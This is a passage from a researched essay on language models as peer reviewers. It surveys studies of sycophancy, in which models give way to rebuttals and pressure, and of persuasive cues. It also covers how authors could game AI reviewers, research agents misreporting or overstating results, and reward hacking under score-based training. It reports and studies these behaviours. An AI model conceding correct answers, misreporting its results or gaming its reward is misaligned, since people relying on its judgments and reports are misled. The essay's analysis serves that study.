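Louis, Vanleke and colleagues (2026), in *Rebuttals Move Peer-Review Scores, but Initial-Review Structure Bounds the Movement*, examined about 73,000 pairs of scores from the same two years of ICLR. They removed the scores from the original reviews and had a language model guess them from the text. Reviewers later raised their scores 31.9% of the time when the model's guess was higher than the actual score, and 8.3% of the time when it was lower. A reviewer who gives HalfLabel a 4 but describes it like a 6 may therefore need little persuading.

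They also tried to predict which scores would rise in 6,705 cases where the reviewer and the authors had a real exchange. Given one review whose score rose and one whose score didn't, predictions based only on the initial review identified the one that rose about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding information about the exchange increased this to 80%, so much of the outcome could already be predicted from the initial review. The most reliable predictors from the exchange were mostly signs of a failed rebuttal.

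These patterns could suggest that human reviewers are too reluctant to change their minds, as many disappointed authors complain. Liu and colleagues designed the randomized trial described earlier partly to test that explanation, and found no significant evidence that reviewers' first scores made them reluctant to revise. But the correction in the trial was plain and no reviewer had to admit a mistake, whereas a real rebuttal is often harder to assess and can be more embarrassing to accept.

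### Do language models give way more than people?

The ICLR averages understate how much human reviewers raise their scores after a reply, because they include reviews the authors never answered. Based on Kargaran and colleagues' figures, about 22% of scores rose in 2024 and 30% in 2025 among reviews that received a reply. If those scores rose by the usual 1.7 points, the average gain after a reply was about 0.35 points in 2024 and 0.49 in 2025, allowing for the few scores that fell.

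| | Human reviewers at ICLR, after a reply | LLM reviewers in the test by Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Share of scores that rose | 22% and 30% | 81% or 89% |
| Typical size of a rise | About 1.7 points | About 0.6 points |
| Average gain | About 0.35 and 0.49 points | 0.42 and 0.65 points |
| What the authors offered | Anything from new experiments to bare assertion | No new evidence |

The LLM reviewers raised their scores far more often than human reviewers do, but by smaller amounts, so their average gain was only slightly larger. Even that difference may not be real, because the two groups used different scales and ICLR had accepted three quarters of the papers in the LLM test, a much higher share than it accepts overall.

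More importantly, human reviewers gave their 0.35 and 0.49 points to replies that often included new results or corrected a misreading, while the models gave a similar amount to replies with no evidence. A borderline paper such as HalfLabel could therefore gain as much from a reply without evidence as from running the X-ray experiment, without the risk that the experiment fails.

People might not have resisted those empty replies either. They also change their scores for reasons unrelated to the evidence, such as a wish to agree with the other reviewers, and none of these experiments gave people and models the same rebuttal. The available figures support the claim that LLM reviewers raise their scores more often than people do, but not that they raise them by many more points. LLM reviewers probably also have worse reasons for the changes, given how they responded to replies without evidence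 and how rebuttals reduced the accuracy of the ReviewerToo personas, but only a direct comparison could confirm this.

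## Why language models give way

An LLM reviewer that raises HalfLabel's score after an empty rebuttal may do so because its training rewarded agreement, because the reply disputes its own earlier verdict, because of the reply's wording, or because the model can't check whether the authors are right. The cause matters in practice because letting the model reason for longer should help if it couldn't check the claim, but might do little if it simply favours agreement.

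Most of the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, puzzles and arithmetic problems. Researchers can count how often a model wrongly gives way only when they know the right answer, and they rarely know it for a paper under review.

### Training that rewards agreement

Developers usually train an assistant in stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, and the result is a *base model*. In *supervised fine-tuning*, it learns from examples of prompts with suitable responses. In *preference training*, people or other models compare pairs of responses, and the developers adjust the model to produce more of the preferred kind.

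For years, researchers mostly blamed preference training for sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) give the best-known account in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They found sycophancy in five assistants across four kinds of writing task, then examined data in which people had compared responses. People were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views, and they sometimes preferred a convincing sycophantic response to a correct one. So did the *preference models* that developers train to predict people's choices. Optimising an assistant against such a model will therefore sometimes favour agreement with the user over truth.

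Sharma and colleagues claimed only that human judgments were probably part of the cause of sycophancy. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common form of preference training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (February 2026) noted that it was often still unclear whether the increase in sycophancy came from the learned reward, the optimisation method or the two together.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues disputed the account more directly in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (November 2026). They chose three small model families whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training, along with most of the training data. They tested every copy for three behaviours: abandoning correct answers after a rebuttal, agreeing with users' opinions, and flattering users who ask for personal advice. The table shows how often the models changed a correct answer to an incorrect one after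 a rebuttal, the behaviour closest to peer review.

| Model family | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

Preference training lowered the rate in two model families and raised it by 3.3 points in the third. Across all three tests, preference training increased sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. In every comparison, the score after supervised fine-tuning was already at least 92% of the score after preference training.

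The researchers also identified a pattern of internal activity that accompanies sycophantic answers and measured how strongly each training dataset activated it. Supervised fine-tuning and preference examples activated it to a similar degree, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. Within the preference data, the preferred responses activated the pattern more than the rejected ones in all three model families. That is consistent with what Sharma and colleagues found in people's choices, even though preference training didn't consistently make the models more sycophantic.

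The result doesn't entirely rule out human preferences as a cause. Larger models wrote much of the fine-tuning data, and those models had been through preference training. A small model could learn to be agreeable by imitating a large one that people had rewarded for it. The models in the three families are also far smaller than those that conferences would probably use.

Studies also disagree about base models. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured 13 models from five families at different training stages. They found that dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but present in every model with later training. The high rates for base models in the table seem to contradict this. However, base models often produce malformed text, so one that changes its answer may be erratic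 rather than compliant. Yang, Zehr and colleagues filtered out some of this text but acknowledge that errors may remain.

Yao and colleagues also found that when the objection named an alternative answer, most of the models with later training gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. If that carries over to reviewing, a high confidence rating on the first review wouldn't make its score less likely to change after a rebuttal.

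### A follow-up or a comparison

Models that give way in conversation can still judge other people's arguments reasonably well. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested whether the form of the exchange explains the difference. They sampled 300 questions from each of five multiple-choice collections, covering common sense, logic, medicine and academic subjects. Eight models answered the questions and wrote out their reasoning. For each model, the researchers picked questions on which another model had disagreed with it, aiming for a set it had answered correctly half the time.

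In one condition, the first model answered a question and then received the other model's full reasoning, presented as a follow-up from the user. In another, it received the question and both answers in a single prompt and had to choose the more accurate answer. Both conditions used the same arguments. The researchers also tried shorter follow-ups, some in a formal style and some in a casual one. The table gives averages across the eight models.

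| How the opposing answer arrived | Adopted overall | Adopted when the model was right | Adopted when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the model's own answer, for comparison | 43.6% | 31.1% | 55.7% |
| Formal follow-up with full reasoning | 56.1% | 45.2% | 66.4% |
| Formal follow-up with half the reasoning | 43.3% | 34.3% | 51.9% |
| Formal follow-up with the answer only | 24.1% | 16.4% | 31.7% |
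| Casual follow-up expressing doubt and naming the answer | 53.8% | 42.5% | 64.5% |
| Casual follow-up disputing one step | 48.6% | 38.1% | 58.8% |
| Casual follow-up flatly asserting the answer | 84.5% | 75.7% | 92.9% |

With full reasoning, the follow-up persuaded seven of the eight models more often than the comparison did. The gap was largest for Llama 3.3 70B (86.0% against 56.5%) and was small and not statistically significant for DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o mini was persuaded less often by the follow-up (37.6%) than by the comparison (46.1%). Conversation therefore makes most of these models more likely to give way.

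The flat assertion was the most successful follow-up, although it contained no reasoning. Kim and Khashabi attribute this to its casual, assertive style. But the formal follow-ups also included an instruction to weigh the new information against the model's earlier analysis, which the flat assertion lacked. A model may also have treated the assertion as an instruction to give a particular answer. The 60-point gap between the flat assertion and the formal answer without reasoning therefore can't be attributed to tone alone.

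The models did respond somewhat to the quality of an argument. They gave up wrong answers more often than right ones in every condition. In a sample of 319 exchanges, a separate model scored both arguments on a 25-point scale. The opposing argument scored 0.89 points higher on average when the first model changed its answer, and the first model's own argument scored 2.58 points higher when it kept its answer. The models seldom apologised when they gave way. They altered or dropped their earlier reasoning to fit the new answer, so a well-argued change of mind was not evidence that they had checked anything.

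A reviewer that reads a rebuttal to its own review is in much the same position as the models that received a follow-up. Its objection about HalfLabel's photographs is the earlier answer, and the authors' reply comes last and contradicts it. If the conversation makes the model yield, a fresh model shown the objection and the reply as two competing positions would side with the objection more often. The average difference of 12.5 points may not apply to reviewing, though, because many systems put the paper, the review and the rebuttal into one new prompt, which partly resembles the comparison and partly the follow-up. Even in the comparison, the models abandoned 31% of their right answers.

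Whether a reviewer gains from listening also depends on how often it was right to begin with. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives a simple rule for this. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *c* the share of wrong answers that the model corrects after a challenge, and *k* the share of right answers that it abandons. The change in accuracy is

Δ = (1 − a)c − ak

so the challenge helps only if *a* is below c / (c + k). Using the averages for full reasoning in the table, and ignoring switches to a third answer, the limit is 66.4 / (66.4 + 45.2), or about 59%. A model that is right more often than that would lose accuracy by responding to objections in this way. For the comparison, the limit rises to about 64%.

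The rule also fits ReviewerToo's "theorist", which became less accurate after rebuttals. Before rebuttals, about 77% of its rejections matched ICLR's decisions, well above its limit of about 59%.

### Persuasive cues

A reply can also contain appeals that have nothing to do with whether the reviewer is right, such as praise for the reviewer or an expert's endorsement. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, tested seven such appeals on 14 language models grading mathematics. They took up to 100 questions from each of six collections and had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate errors. The models graded each solution from 0 to 5, with and without an added appeal.

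The next table covers four of the models. Each appeal could raise the average grade in 24 cases, one for each combination of model and collection. The last column averages only the cases in which the grade rose.

| Appeal | Cases in which the average grade rose | Average rise in those cases |
|---|---|---|
| The grader approved similar work before | 22 of 24 | 3.55% |
| An expert endorses the solution | 18 | 2.49% |
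| The author's effort deserves fair treatment | 23 | 2.34% |
| The grader's role fits with approving the solution | 20 | 2.33% |
| Most people agree with the solution | 11 | 1.41% |
| The grader is perceptive | 16 | 1.21% |
| The author worked under hardship | 7 | 0.89% |

These rises are small. They are percentages of the original grade, and the largest was 8.0%, when GPT-3.5 Turbo's average on one collection went from 3.88 to 4.19. Averaging only the successful cases also overstates the typical effect, because some appeals backfired. Mentioning hardship lowered the grades that Qwen 2.5 72B gave on all six collections.

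The grades given without any appeal are more worrying. Qwen 2.5 14B, for example, gave these faulty solutions average grades between 3.02 and 3.70 out of 5. Some of those marks may be fair partial credit, but missing an error can add far more unearned marks than flattery does.

Hwang and colleagues found that larger models were not much better at resisting appeals than smaller ones, that combining appeals had more effect than using one, and that warnings in the prompt helped only partly. All the models they tested are now old. Their results show that irrelevant cues can shift a grade, but they don't show that such cues account for most of the rise in grades after a rebuttal.

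A later experiment suggests that they don't. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) had users press a wrong answer or a contestable position on eight recent models over three turns. In some conversations the user only repeated the claim, and in others the user put a fallacious argument or an emotional appeal before the same words. By the last turn, the models had adopted the user's position in 15.0% of conversations with plain repetition, 12.9% with fallacies and 13.2% with emotional appeals. Of the concessions that lasted to the end, 84% began right after the first push.

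The two experiments are compatible. Hwang and colleagues compared solutions with and without an appeal, while the later experiment added appeals to messages in which the user already contradicted the model. Once a user has objected, adding an appeal may have no further effect.

### Plausible explanations

HalfLabel's authors could reply that everyday photographs contain the same edges and textures as any other picture, so the method should carry over to X-rays. This reply addresses the objection and sounds reasonable, but it isn't evidence that the method works on X-rays. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to such explanations.

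In October 2026 the researchers reported results for 14 models that read both images and text. Each model saw an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and judged whether the answer was correct. The main set had 180 questions, 96 paired with a wrong answer and 84 with a right one. They kept each answer fixed and added a plain justification, a step-by-step rationale or an argument that used one of 41 persuasion techniques.

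| Explanation with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step rationale | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

The persuasive arguments misled the judges no more than the plain justifications did. Three language models, two of which were also judges, rated how much rhetoric each of the 41 techniques added. These ratings had no correlation with how much less often the judges rejected wrong answers. An explanation dense with information misled the judges about as much as one that used threats.

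The judges also became more willing to accept right answers. To separate greater willingness from worse judgment, the researchers used two measures from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(W) − z(R)

criterion = ½[z(W) + z(R)]

W is the share of wrong answers the judge rejects, R is the share of right answers it rejects, and z converts a share into units of the standard normal distribution. A higher d′ means the judge separates right from wrong better, and a lower criterion means it accepts answers more readily. Based on the averages in the table, a plain justification raises d′ only from 0.54 to 0.61 but lowers the criterion from −0.46 to −0.84. The researchers' judge-by-judge analysis also found that explanations made judges more willing to accept both right and wrong answers, without clearly changing how well they told the two apart.

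An explanation made the judges more lenient only if it fit the answer, whether or not it fit the image. Extra text alone didn't have this effect. Generic text that offered no support for the answer made the judges slightly stricter, and an explanation borrowed from another question made all 14 of them much stricter.

Two of the newer judges were exceptions, rejecting more wrong answers when these came with a plain justification than when they came with no explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rejection rate rose from 61.5% to 67.7%, and GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 28.1% to 38.5%. However, Luna became more accepting on a separate set of questions, so its resistance is not general.

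### When checking is hard

If models accept plausible accounts because they can't check them, they should resist more when checking is easy. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues tested this directly in their experiment. They wrote logic puzzles in which a list of clues determines, for example, who owns which pet. Each puzzle came with two questions. For one, a single clue could refute the wrong answer that the user pushed, while for the other the model had to combine 4 to 16 clues.

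With reasoning switched off, the eight models adopted the wrong answer in 6.4% of conversations when one clue refuted it and in 48.0% when refuting it took 12 or 16 clues. They gave up well-known facts only 1.3% of the time. On the harder puzzle questions, they gave way in 3.5% of conversations when they could reliably solve the question and in 35.5% when they couldn't. Most concessions came from models that had no sound answer of their own to abandon.

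*TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) is harder to reconcile with this explanation. It tests models as tutors in statics, the study of forces on structures at rest. A student shows the model correct work and insists that it is wrong. Three open models agreed with the student on 34.6% of the problems they had solved themselves. The rates ranged from 20.0% for MiniMax-M3 to 50.0% for GLM-5.3-Flash. A model that can solve a problem evidently doesn't always use its solution when someone objects.

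Peer review also involves questions with no definite answer, such as whether two collections of photographs are enough. In the conversations about personal choices, where there was nothing to verify and no obvious training rule against agreeing, the eight models endorsed the user's choice 77.0% of the time. On contested policy questions, the rate ranged from 0.4% for Grok 4.3 to 51.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A model judging a paper's importance may depend on its training in a similar way, although a paper provides far more to argue from than a statement of preference does.

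### Newer models and more reasoning

Dunlap, Parent and Widenhorn (2026), in *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals*, compared 17 combinations of OpenAI model and reasoning effort on two introductory physics problems. They put an invented answer into the conversation as though the model had given it, then had the user argue for a different one. They tested every pair of answers in both orders.

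This design separates sycophancy from knowledge. For two answers x and y, the researchers measured how often the model switched from x to y when the user argued for y, and from y to x when the user argued for x. The score is the smaller of the two rates, averaged over all pairs. A model that can identify x as the right answer should switch only to x and score 0, while a model that always switches to the user's answer scores 1.

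| Model and reasoning effort | Ball on a ramp | Ball on a string, with a picture |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| o3 | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5 nano, high effort | 0.03 or less | 1.00 |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 0.03 or less | 0.06 |

Newer models and models run at higher effort were generally less sycophantic, but GPT-5 nano shows that neither is enough to prevent sycophancy. It hardly gave way on the ramp problem but always gave way on the string problem, where it often misread the picture. GPT-5 at minimal effort scored 0 for sycophancy on the string problem, but it mostly stuck to whatever answer the conversation attributed to it and accepted a correct rebuttal only 15% of the time. The experiment had only two problems and no significance tests, so it illustrates the trend but doesn't establish it.

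Later measurements give stronger evidence that reasoning helps, at least on problems with a definite answer. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues reran two of their models at maximum effort. On the harder puzzle questions, Claude Sonnet 5's concessions fell from 19.2% to 0% and GPT-5.6 Luna's from 12.5% to 0%, because both models could now solve nearly all of them. Sonnet 5's 0% excludes some replies on the largest problems that ran out of space. On personal choices, Sonnet 5's endorsement rate fell from 44.2% to 25.2%, but Luna's stayed at about 90%.

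Lee found that extra reasoning helped small models in a different way, by letting them correct more of their mistakes. After a bare challenge, Qwen3-4B was allowed either 96 or 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text) before its final answer. With the longer limit, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers instead of 12.3%, but it also abandoned 13.6% of its right ones instead of 8.4%. Its accuracy after the challenge rose by 5.7 points with the longer limit and fell by 1.3 points, within the range of chance, with the shorter one. An LLM reviewer that must return a new score at once may therefore miss valid corrections as well as make bad concessions.

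Other results suggest that reasoning does not always help models resist pressure. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that pressure increased agreement about as much in reasoning models (11.3 points) as in others (11.0 points), though the models were mostly from 2025 or earlier. Models can also use reasoning to justify agreeing with a wrong answer. In an example from *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (2026), GPT-5.1 correctly worked out that a shopper had spent $16, then invented a bag fee to reach the user's figure of $19.

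Short tests may no longer detect the problem in recent models. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0% on almost every sycophancy probe, including one for retracting answers under pushback. The researchers took this as a sign that the probes had become too easy, which is plausible because other recent models fail on harder problems.

### What the explanations predict in peer review

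None of the rebuttal experiments on LLM reviewers separates these causes, but different changes should reduce HalfLabel's unearned gain depending on which causes are responsible.

| Possible cause | Change that should reduce the gain | Evidence from peer review |
|---|---|---|
| Training to agree with the user | Present the reply as a third party's document, not as the user's message | No direct test |
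| Being challenged on an earlier verdict | Show a fresh model the objection and the reply as two competing positions | No direct test |
| Persuasive cues | Keep the reply's claims but remove its appeals and confident tone | Tests of wording in papers, but not in rebuttals |
| Inability to check | Let the model reason for longer, or choose a claim that the paper quickly settles | No direct test |

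The existing evidence fits several explanations. Confident rebuttals raised the scores of rejected papers as much as those of the best papers. The models may have lowered their bar for everyone, as the multimodal judges did, but a model trained to agree would produce the same result. Current models refused to approve flawed clinical methods for a confident user, which is evidence against a general tendency to agree. But those flaws were easy to find, so models may still give way when they can't check a claim. The refusals also don't show how models respond to being challenged, which wasn't tested.

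Two false replies from HalfLabel's authors would help to tell the causes apart. In one, they say that the appendix already reports results on X-rays, when it doesn't. In the other, they say that the method is general by design. If both replies have the same tone and arrive in the same way, agreement, conversation or wording should raise the score by a similar amount after either one. If the model gives way because it can't check a claim, it should reject the claim about the appendix, which it can check, and give way to the claim about the design.

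## Judging research whose authors gain from overselling it

Experiments on fixed sets of papers leave out how authors respond to incentives. If HalfLabel's authors learn that an LLM reviewer gives higher scores to methods described as "general by design", they have a reason to use the phrase whether or not it describes their method accurately.

### Cheap talk and checkable evidence

Economists call a message *cheap talk* when the sender can say anything without penalty and the receiver can't verify it. In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed a sender with private information and a receiver who acts on the sender's message. They found that the message can reveal less when the two parties' interests are further apart. An author who wants acceptance whether or not the method works is an extreme case, because any wording that helps a sound paper would help an unsound one just as much.

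Suppose 30 of 100 papers describe methods that really are general and the other 70 don't. The table compares a bare claim of generality with a passed test on X-rays, before and after authors learn that the reviewer rewards both. All the numbers are invented.

| What the reviewer finds | General methods (of 30) | Other methods (of 70) | Probability that the method is general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of generality, before | 27 | 14 | 27/41 ≈ 0.66 |
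| Claim of generality, after | 27 | 63 | 27/90 = 0.30 |
| Passed X-ray test, before | 24 | 14 | 24/38 ≈ 0.63 |
| Passed X-ray test, after | 24 | 14 | 24/38 ≈ 0.63 |

At first, the claim is slightly better evidence than the test. Later, the claim loses all its value as evidence, while the test keeps its value because an author's desire for acceptance doesn't help a method pass. An LLM that learned from older papers might still treat the claim as though it meant 0.66.

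In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom studied sellers who can withhold evidence but can't fake it. Suppose three teams know that their methods reach 90%, 75% and 60% accuracy on X-rays. If none of them reports its figure, the reviewer expects the average, 75%. The first team therefore gains by reporting 90%. The reviewer now expects 67.5% from the other two, so the second team reports 75%. Only the third stays silent, and the reviewer can infer that its figure is 60%. A reviewer can therefore learn a lot from authors who care only about acceptance, if it treats missing evidence with suspicion.

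The argument depends on the reviewer knowing that the authors have the evidence. Otherwise, a team that never tested X-rays looks the same as one hiding a failure. Authors can also mislead with true numbers by testing ten collections of images and reporting only the best three.

The reviewer must also be able to verify what the authors disclose. An LLM reviewer that sees only the paper and can't spot invented numbers has to take even a results table partly on trust. The table's value as evidence then depends on what the authors would lose if caught lying.

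### When overclaiming pays

Suppose overclaiming raises the chance of acceptance by *g*, acceptance is worth *V* to the authors, someone detects the overclaim with probability *d*, and detection costs the authors a penalty *L*. Overclaiming pays when

g × V > d × L

Evidence framing changed the share of reviews scoring 6 or higher by 13 percentage points, which can serve as *g*. The effect on a paper's acceptance would usually be smaller, since other reviewers also score it. With this *g* and a penalty equal to the value of acceptance, the chance of detection must exceed 13% to deter authors who care only about the payoff.

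| Penalty if caught | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|
| Four times the value of acceptance | More than about 3% |
| Equal to the value of acceptance | More than 13% |
| Half the value of acceptance | More than 26% |
| A tenth of the value of acceptance | No rate is high enough |

The last row may be the most realistic for ordinary overclaiming. A reviewer who notices "any kind of image" will often just ask the authors to narrow the wording, which is a small penalty. Rejection is a heavier penalty but still a limited one, because the authors can submit the paper elsewhere. Suppose HalfLabel's chance of acceptance is 30% with honest wording and 43% with an undetected overclaim, and detection always leads to rejection. The chance of detection must then exceed 30% before honest wording gives the paper a better chance of acceptance.

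False alarms weaken deterrence. If honest authors also face the penalty with probability *f*, only the difference between *d* and *f* discourages overclaiming. The o3 fabrication check flagged about 82% of fabricated papers and 45% of genuine ones. That 37-point difference would be enough to deter authors in the example above, but the conference would penalise nearly half of its honest authors.

*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) treats the general problem as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure can stop being a good one once people aim for it. It argues that research need not drift from real quality towards whatever reviewers reward. The outcome depends on how much effort verification takes, which AI could reduce.

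### Keeping the version the reviewer likes best

An author who can use the conference's LLM reviewer before submitting can test what it rewards. Suppose the author writes 20 drafts of HalfLabel with the same experiments, gets one review of each and submits the one with the highest score. The reviewer's scores for the same draft have a standard deviation of 0.5 points between runs, and the drafts' true average scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 points.

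If both kinds of variation follow a normal distribution, the winning draft will score about 1.1 points above the average draft. Most of that is luck, and only about 0.3 points will remain when the conference runs a new review. With eight reviews per draft, the lasting gain rises to about 0.5 points, even though the research hasn't improved.

That is a fairly blind search. Yang and colleagues got their larger gains by using the reviewer's criticism to guide the changes. But honest authors also improve their papers by responding to criticism, so a revised paper can deserve its higher score.

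In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) simulated several rounds of peer review and revision. They took 100 human-written ICLR papers and had a research agent write 100 more from the same keywords. The agent predicted the results of its experiments instead of running them, which saved time. DeepSeek-R1 played all the roles in the review, including the authors who wrote the rebuttals. The simulation accepted papers that averaged at least 6 out of 10. DeepSeek-V3 then used the reviews to revise rejected papers, and the reviewers scored them again.

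The first revision raised the average score of 22 AI-written papers from 5.79 to 6.09 and that of 35 human-written papers from 5.66 to 6.02. Both gains were statistically significant and moved the averages across the acceptance threshold. By the third round, the simulation had accepted every AI-written paper.

Human annotators examined 230 problems that the reviews had raised in the 22 AI-written papers and set aside 56 that no change of text could resolve. The revised text was better for 81 of the remaining 174, or 47%. Li, Gu and colleagues take this as support for the higher scores, and the revisions evidently improved some passages. But the agent never ran any of the experiments, so none of the 0.30-point increase can have come from better evidence.

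Some of the gain may also be luck. The simulation revised only papers that had scored below 6, and low scores tend to rise on a second reading. Resubmitting some of the rejected papers unchanged would have shown how large that rise is.

Style probably accounts for some of it too. In a separate test, the researchers had a language model polish 40% of the text in human-written papers while preserving the content, and the papers' average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. That 0.25 gain is most of the 0.36 that human-written papers gained from a full revision, although the two tests may have used different papers.

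The scores also matched human opinion poorly. In the first round, AI-written papers averaged 6.21 and human-written ones 5.94. The researchers then picked 15 pairs of papers on the same topics in which the AI-written paper had scored much higher. Annotators preferred the human-written paper in 57% of their judgments and the AI-written one in 33%.

*AppliedScientist* (2026) reports a larger gain from revision guided by an AI reviewer. Across 30 papers, the average score rose from 5.37 to 6.53 for the best revision of each, and the number scoring at least 6 rose from 12 to 30. Scores from a second AI reviewer showed the same upward trend, which the researchers interpret as a real gain in quality. This makes it less likely that the revisions exploited one reviewer's quirks, but it can't rule out biases that both reviewers share. Abstracts tuned to score well with one model have already been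 shown to score well with others. The 6.53 also partly reflects luck, because it includes only the best revision of each paper.

### Rebuttals drafted by language models

Long, confident replies used to take effort to write, so authors might have saved them for objections they thought were wrong. A language model can now draft one for every objection in a few minutes.

Several systems are designed to keep false claims out of such drafts. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Paper2Rebuttal*, warn that models trained directly on past reviews and replies often fabricate experimental results. Their system splits the review into separate concerns, finds relevant passages in the paper or the literature, and shows the authors a plan before writing the reply. If a reviewer asks for a new experiment, the system adds it to a to-do list and leaves a blank in the reply for the result.

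*Defend* (Khatri and Patwardhan, 2026) tested model-written replies to reviewers on a small scale, with 13 reviews of four papers. When Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, wrote a reply in one step, it scored only 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness. The score rose to 0.74 when the model answered one criticism at a time and was given human labels for whether the criticism was mistaken and what sort of answer it needed. The one-step replies also scored 0.12 for refuting criticism where the real authors had refuted it. So a language model doesn't automatically argue as forcefully as a determined author, but an author can easily tell it to.

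*InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write rebuttals, so the model learns to produce whatever earns a higher reward. Part of the reward discourages invented facts. The model learned the required format within about 100 training steps, but its score for avoiding invented facts improved much more slowly.

These safeguards protect authors who want an accurate reply, but HalfLabel's authors could use the same tools to find the most plausible defence of the phrase "any kind of image" and leave out the plan to test X-rays.

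### Do research agents overstate their results?

AI systems that write papers could oversell their work for the same reason people do, if something rewards them for favorable verdicts, or they could oversell it by mistake. The result is the same for the reviewer, but the remedy may differ.

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) compares reviews of 117 computer-science papers written by agents, with and without access to the agents' files. A reviewer that saw only the manuscripts scored the papers of the best agent, Claude Code, about as highly as the average human submission to ICLR 2025. When reviewers could also inspect the files, scores dropped sharply, and none of the 117 papers reached the standard of a leading conference. The share of papers that didn't match their own files ranged from 5% for the agent Codex to 77% for Kimi Code.

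*Into the Unknown* (2026) asked agents to write follow-ups to recent scientific papers on 15 open problems. A language model audited the integrity of all 135 submissions before judging their science, and only 21 passed. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) checked 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions against the agents' files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers came from a different experiment, metric or run in those files, rather than being invented. The audit's tests almost never found outright cheating, such as training on the test data.

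Random mix-ups would make some results look worse, so mixing up results is not necessarily overselling. The figure of 21 also depends on the auditor. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a different model audit 30 of the submissions, it passed twice as many as the original auditor had.

Agents also misjudge their results while still working. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined records of agents on two tasks, training a small language model faster and designing computer hardware. Of the results that agents read as improvements, only 16% in the first task and 29% in the second beat the best result so far. Yet agents built later experiments on 91% and 52% of these supposed improvements. An agent that wanted only to impress a reviewer would have no reason to rely on a false result in its own work, so these look like honest errors. They would still lead to overclaiming if they reached the paper.

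The best evidence on the other side comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished conference papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The researchers who had written those papers then reviewed the agents' work and scored it 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. But the study found no sign that the main agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to reach a more attractive conclusion. The agents had started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results. In five cases a subordinate agent misreported something, and the main agent caught it each time.

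An LLM reviewer repeatedly examined two agents' drafts and never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, which is the opposite of overselling but didn't fix the experiments. When another reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, both agents gave that verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports.

One of the papers did overclaim, but from a negative result. After a few methods failed to detect when data had changed, the agent concluded that no method of that type could work. Viet Nguyen, the expert who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap". A reviewer who looks only for boasting would miss this kind of overclaim.

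Two papers and one repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol can't show how agents usually behave. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe another case, InnovationEval, where agents made many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset and barely mentioned the selection. Little of the improvement remained without this improper selection. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study in which automated review accepted 10 of 37 manuscripts from autonomous systems, and human reviewers then found fabricated or unsupported claims in the accepted work. Overstatement is therefore common in some systems but not inevitable, and often comes from carelessness or selection rather than fabrication.

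### Using the reviewer's score as a training reward

Kirgis and colleagues' agents received reviews but weren't trained on them. A developer could go further and train a model to write papers that earn higher scores. *CycleResearcher* (2024) took an early step by training one model on past reviews and using that model's average score, from 1 to 10, as the reward for a second model that writes papers.

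Searching for the best draft affects only one paper, but training affects every paper the model writes afterwards. The model can learn to oversell without intending to deceive anyone. Suppose a successful X-ray experiment adds a full point to HalfLabel's score but takes a week and often fails, while bolder wording adds 0.3 points immediately. The model will tend to learn the bolder wording first, because it is rewarded in almost every attempt.

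Training on judges' scores has already produced similar behaviour in creative writing. In *Writing-Zero* (2025), a model trained on scores from a standard reward model began appending praise or justification of its own work. On average, these additions were more than three times as long as those of a model trained only on examples, and about seven times as long as those of a model trained with a reward designed to resist this problem.

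*Debate as Reward* (2026) used language models to judge research ideas. When a proposal was vague, a judge could fill in the missing idea in its own reasoning and then credit the proposal for it. The researchers tried more than 50 prompts for the judge and had several models deliberate. An LLM reviewer could make the same mistake if it reads "general by design" and works out for itself why the method might be general.

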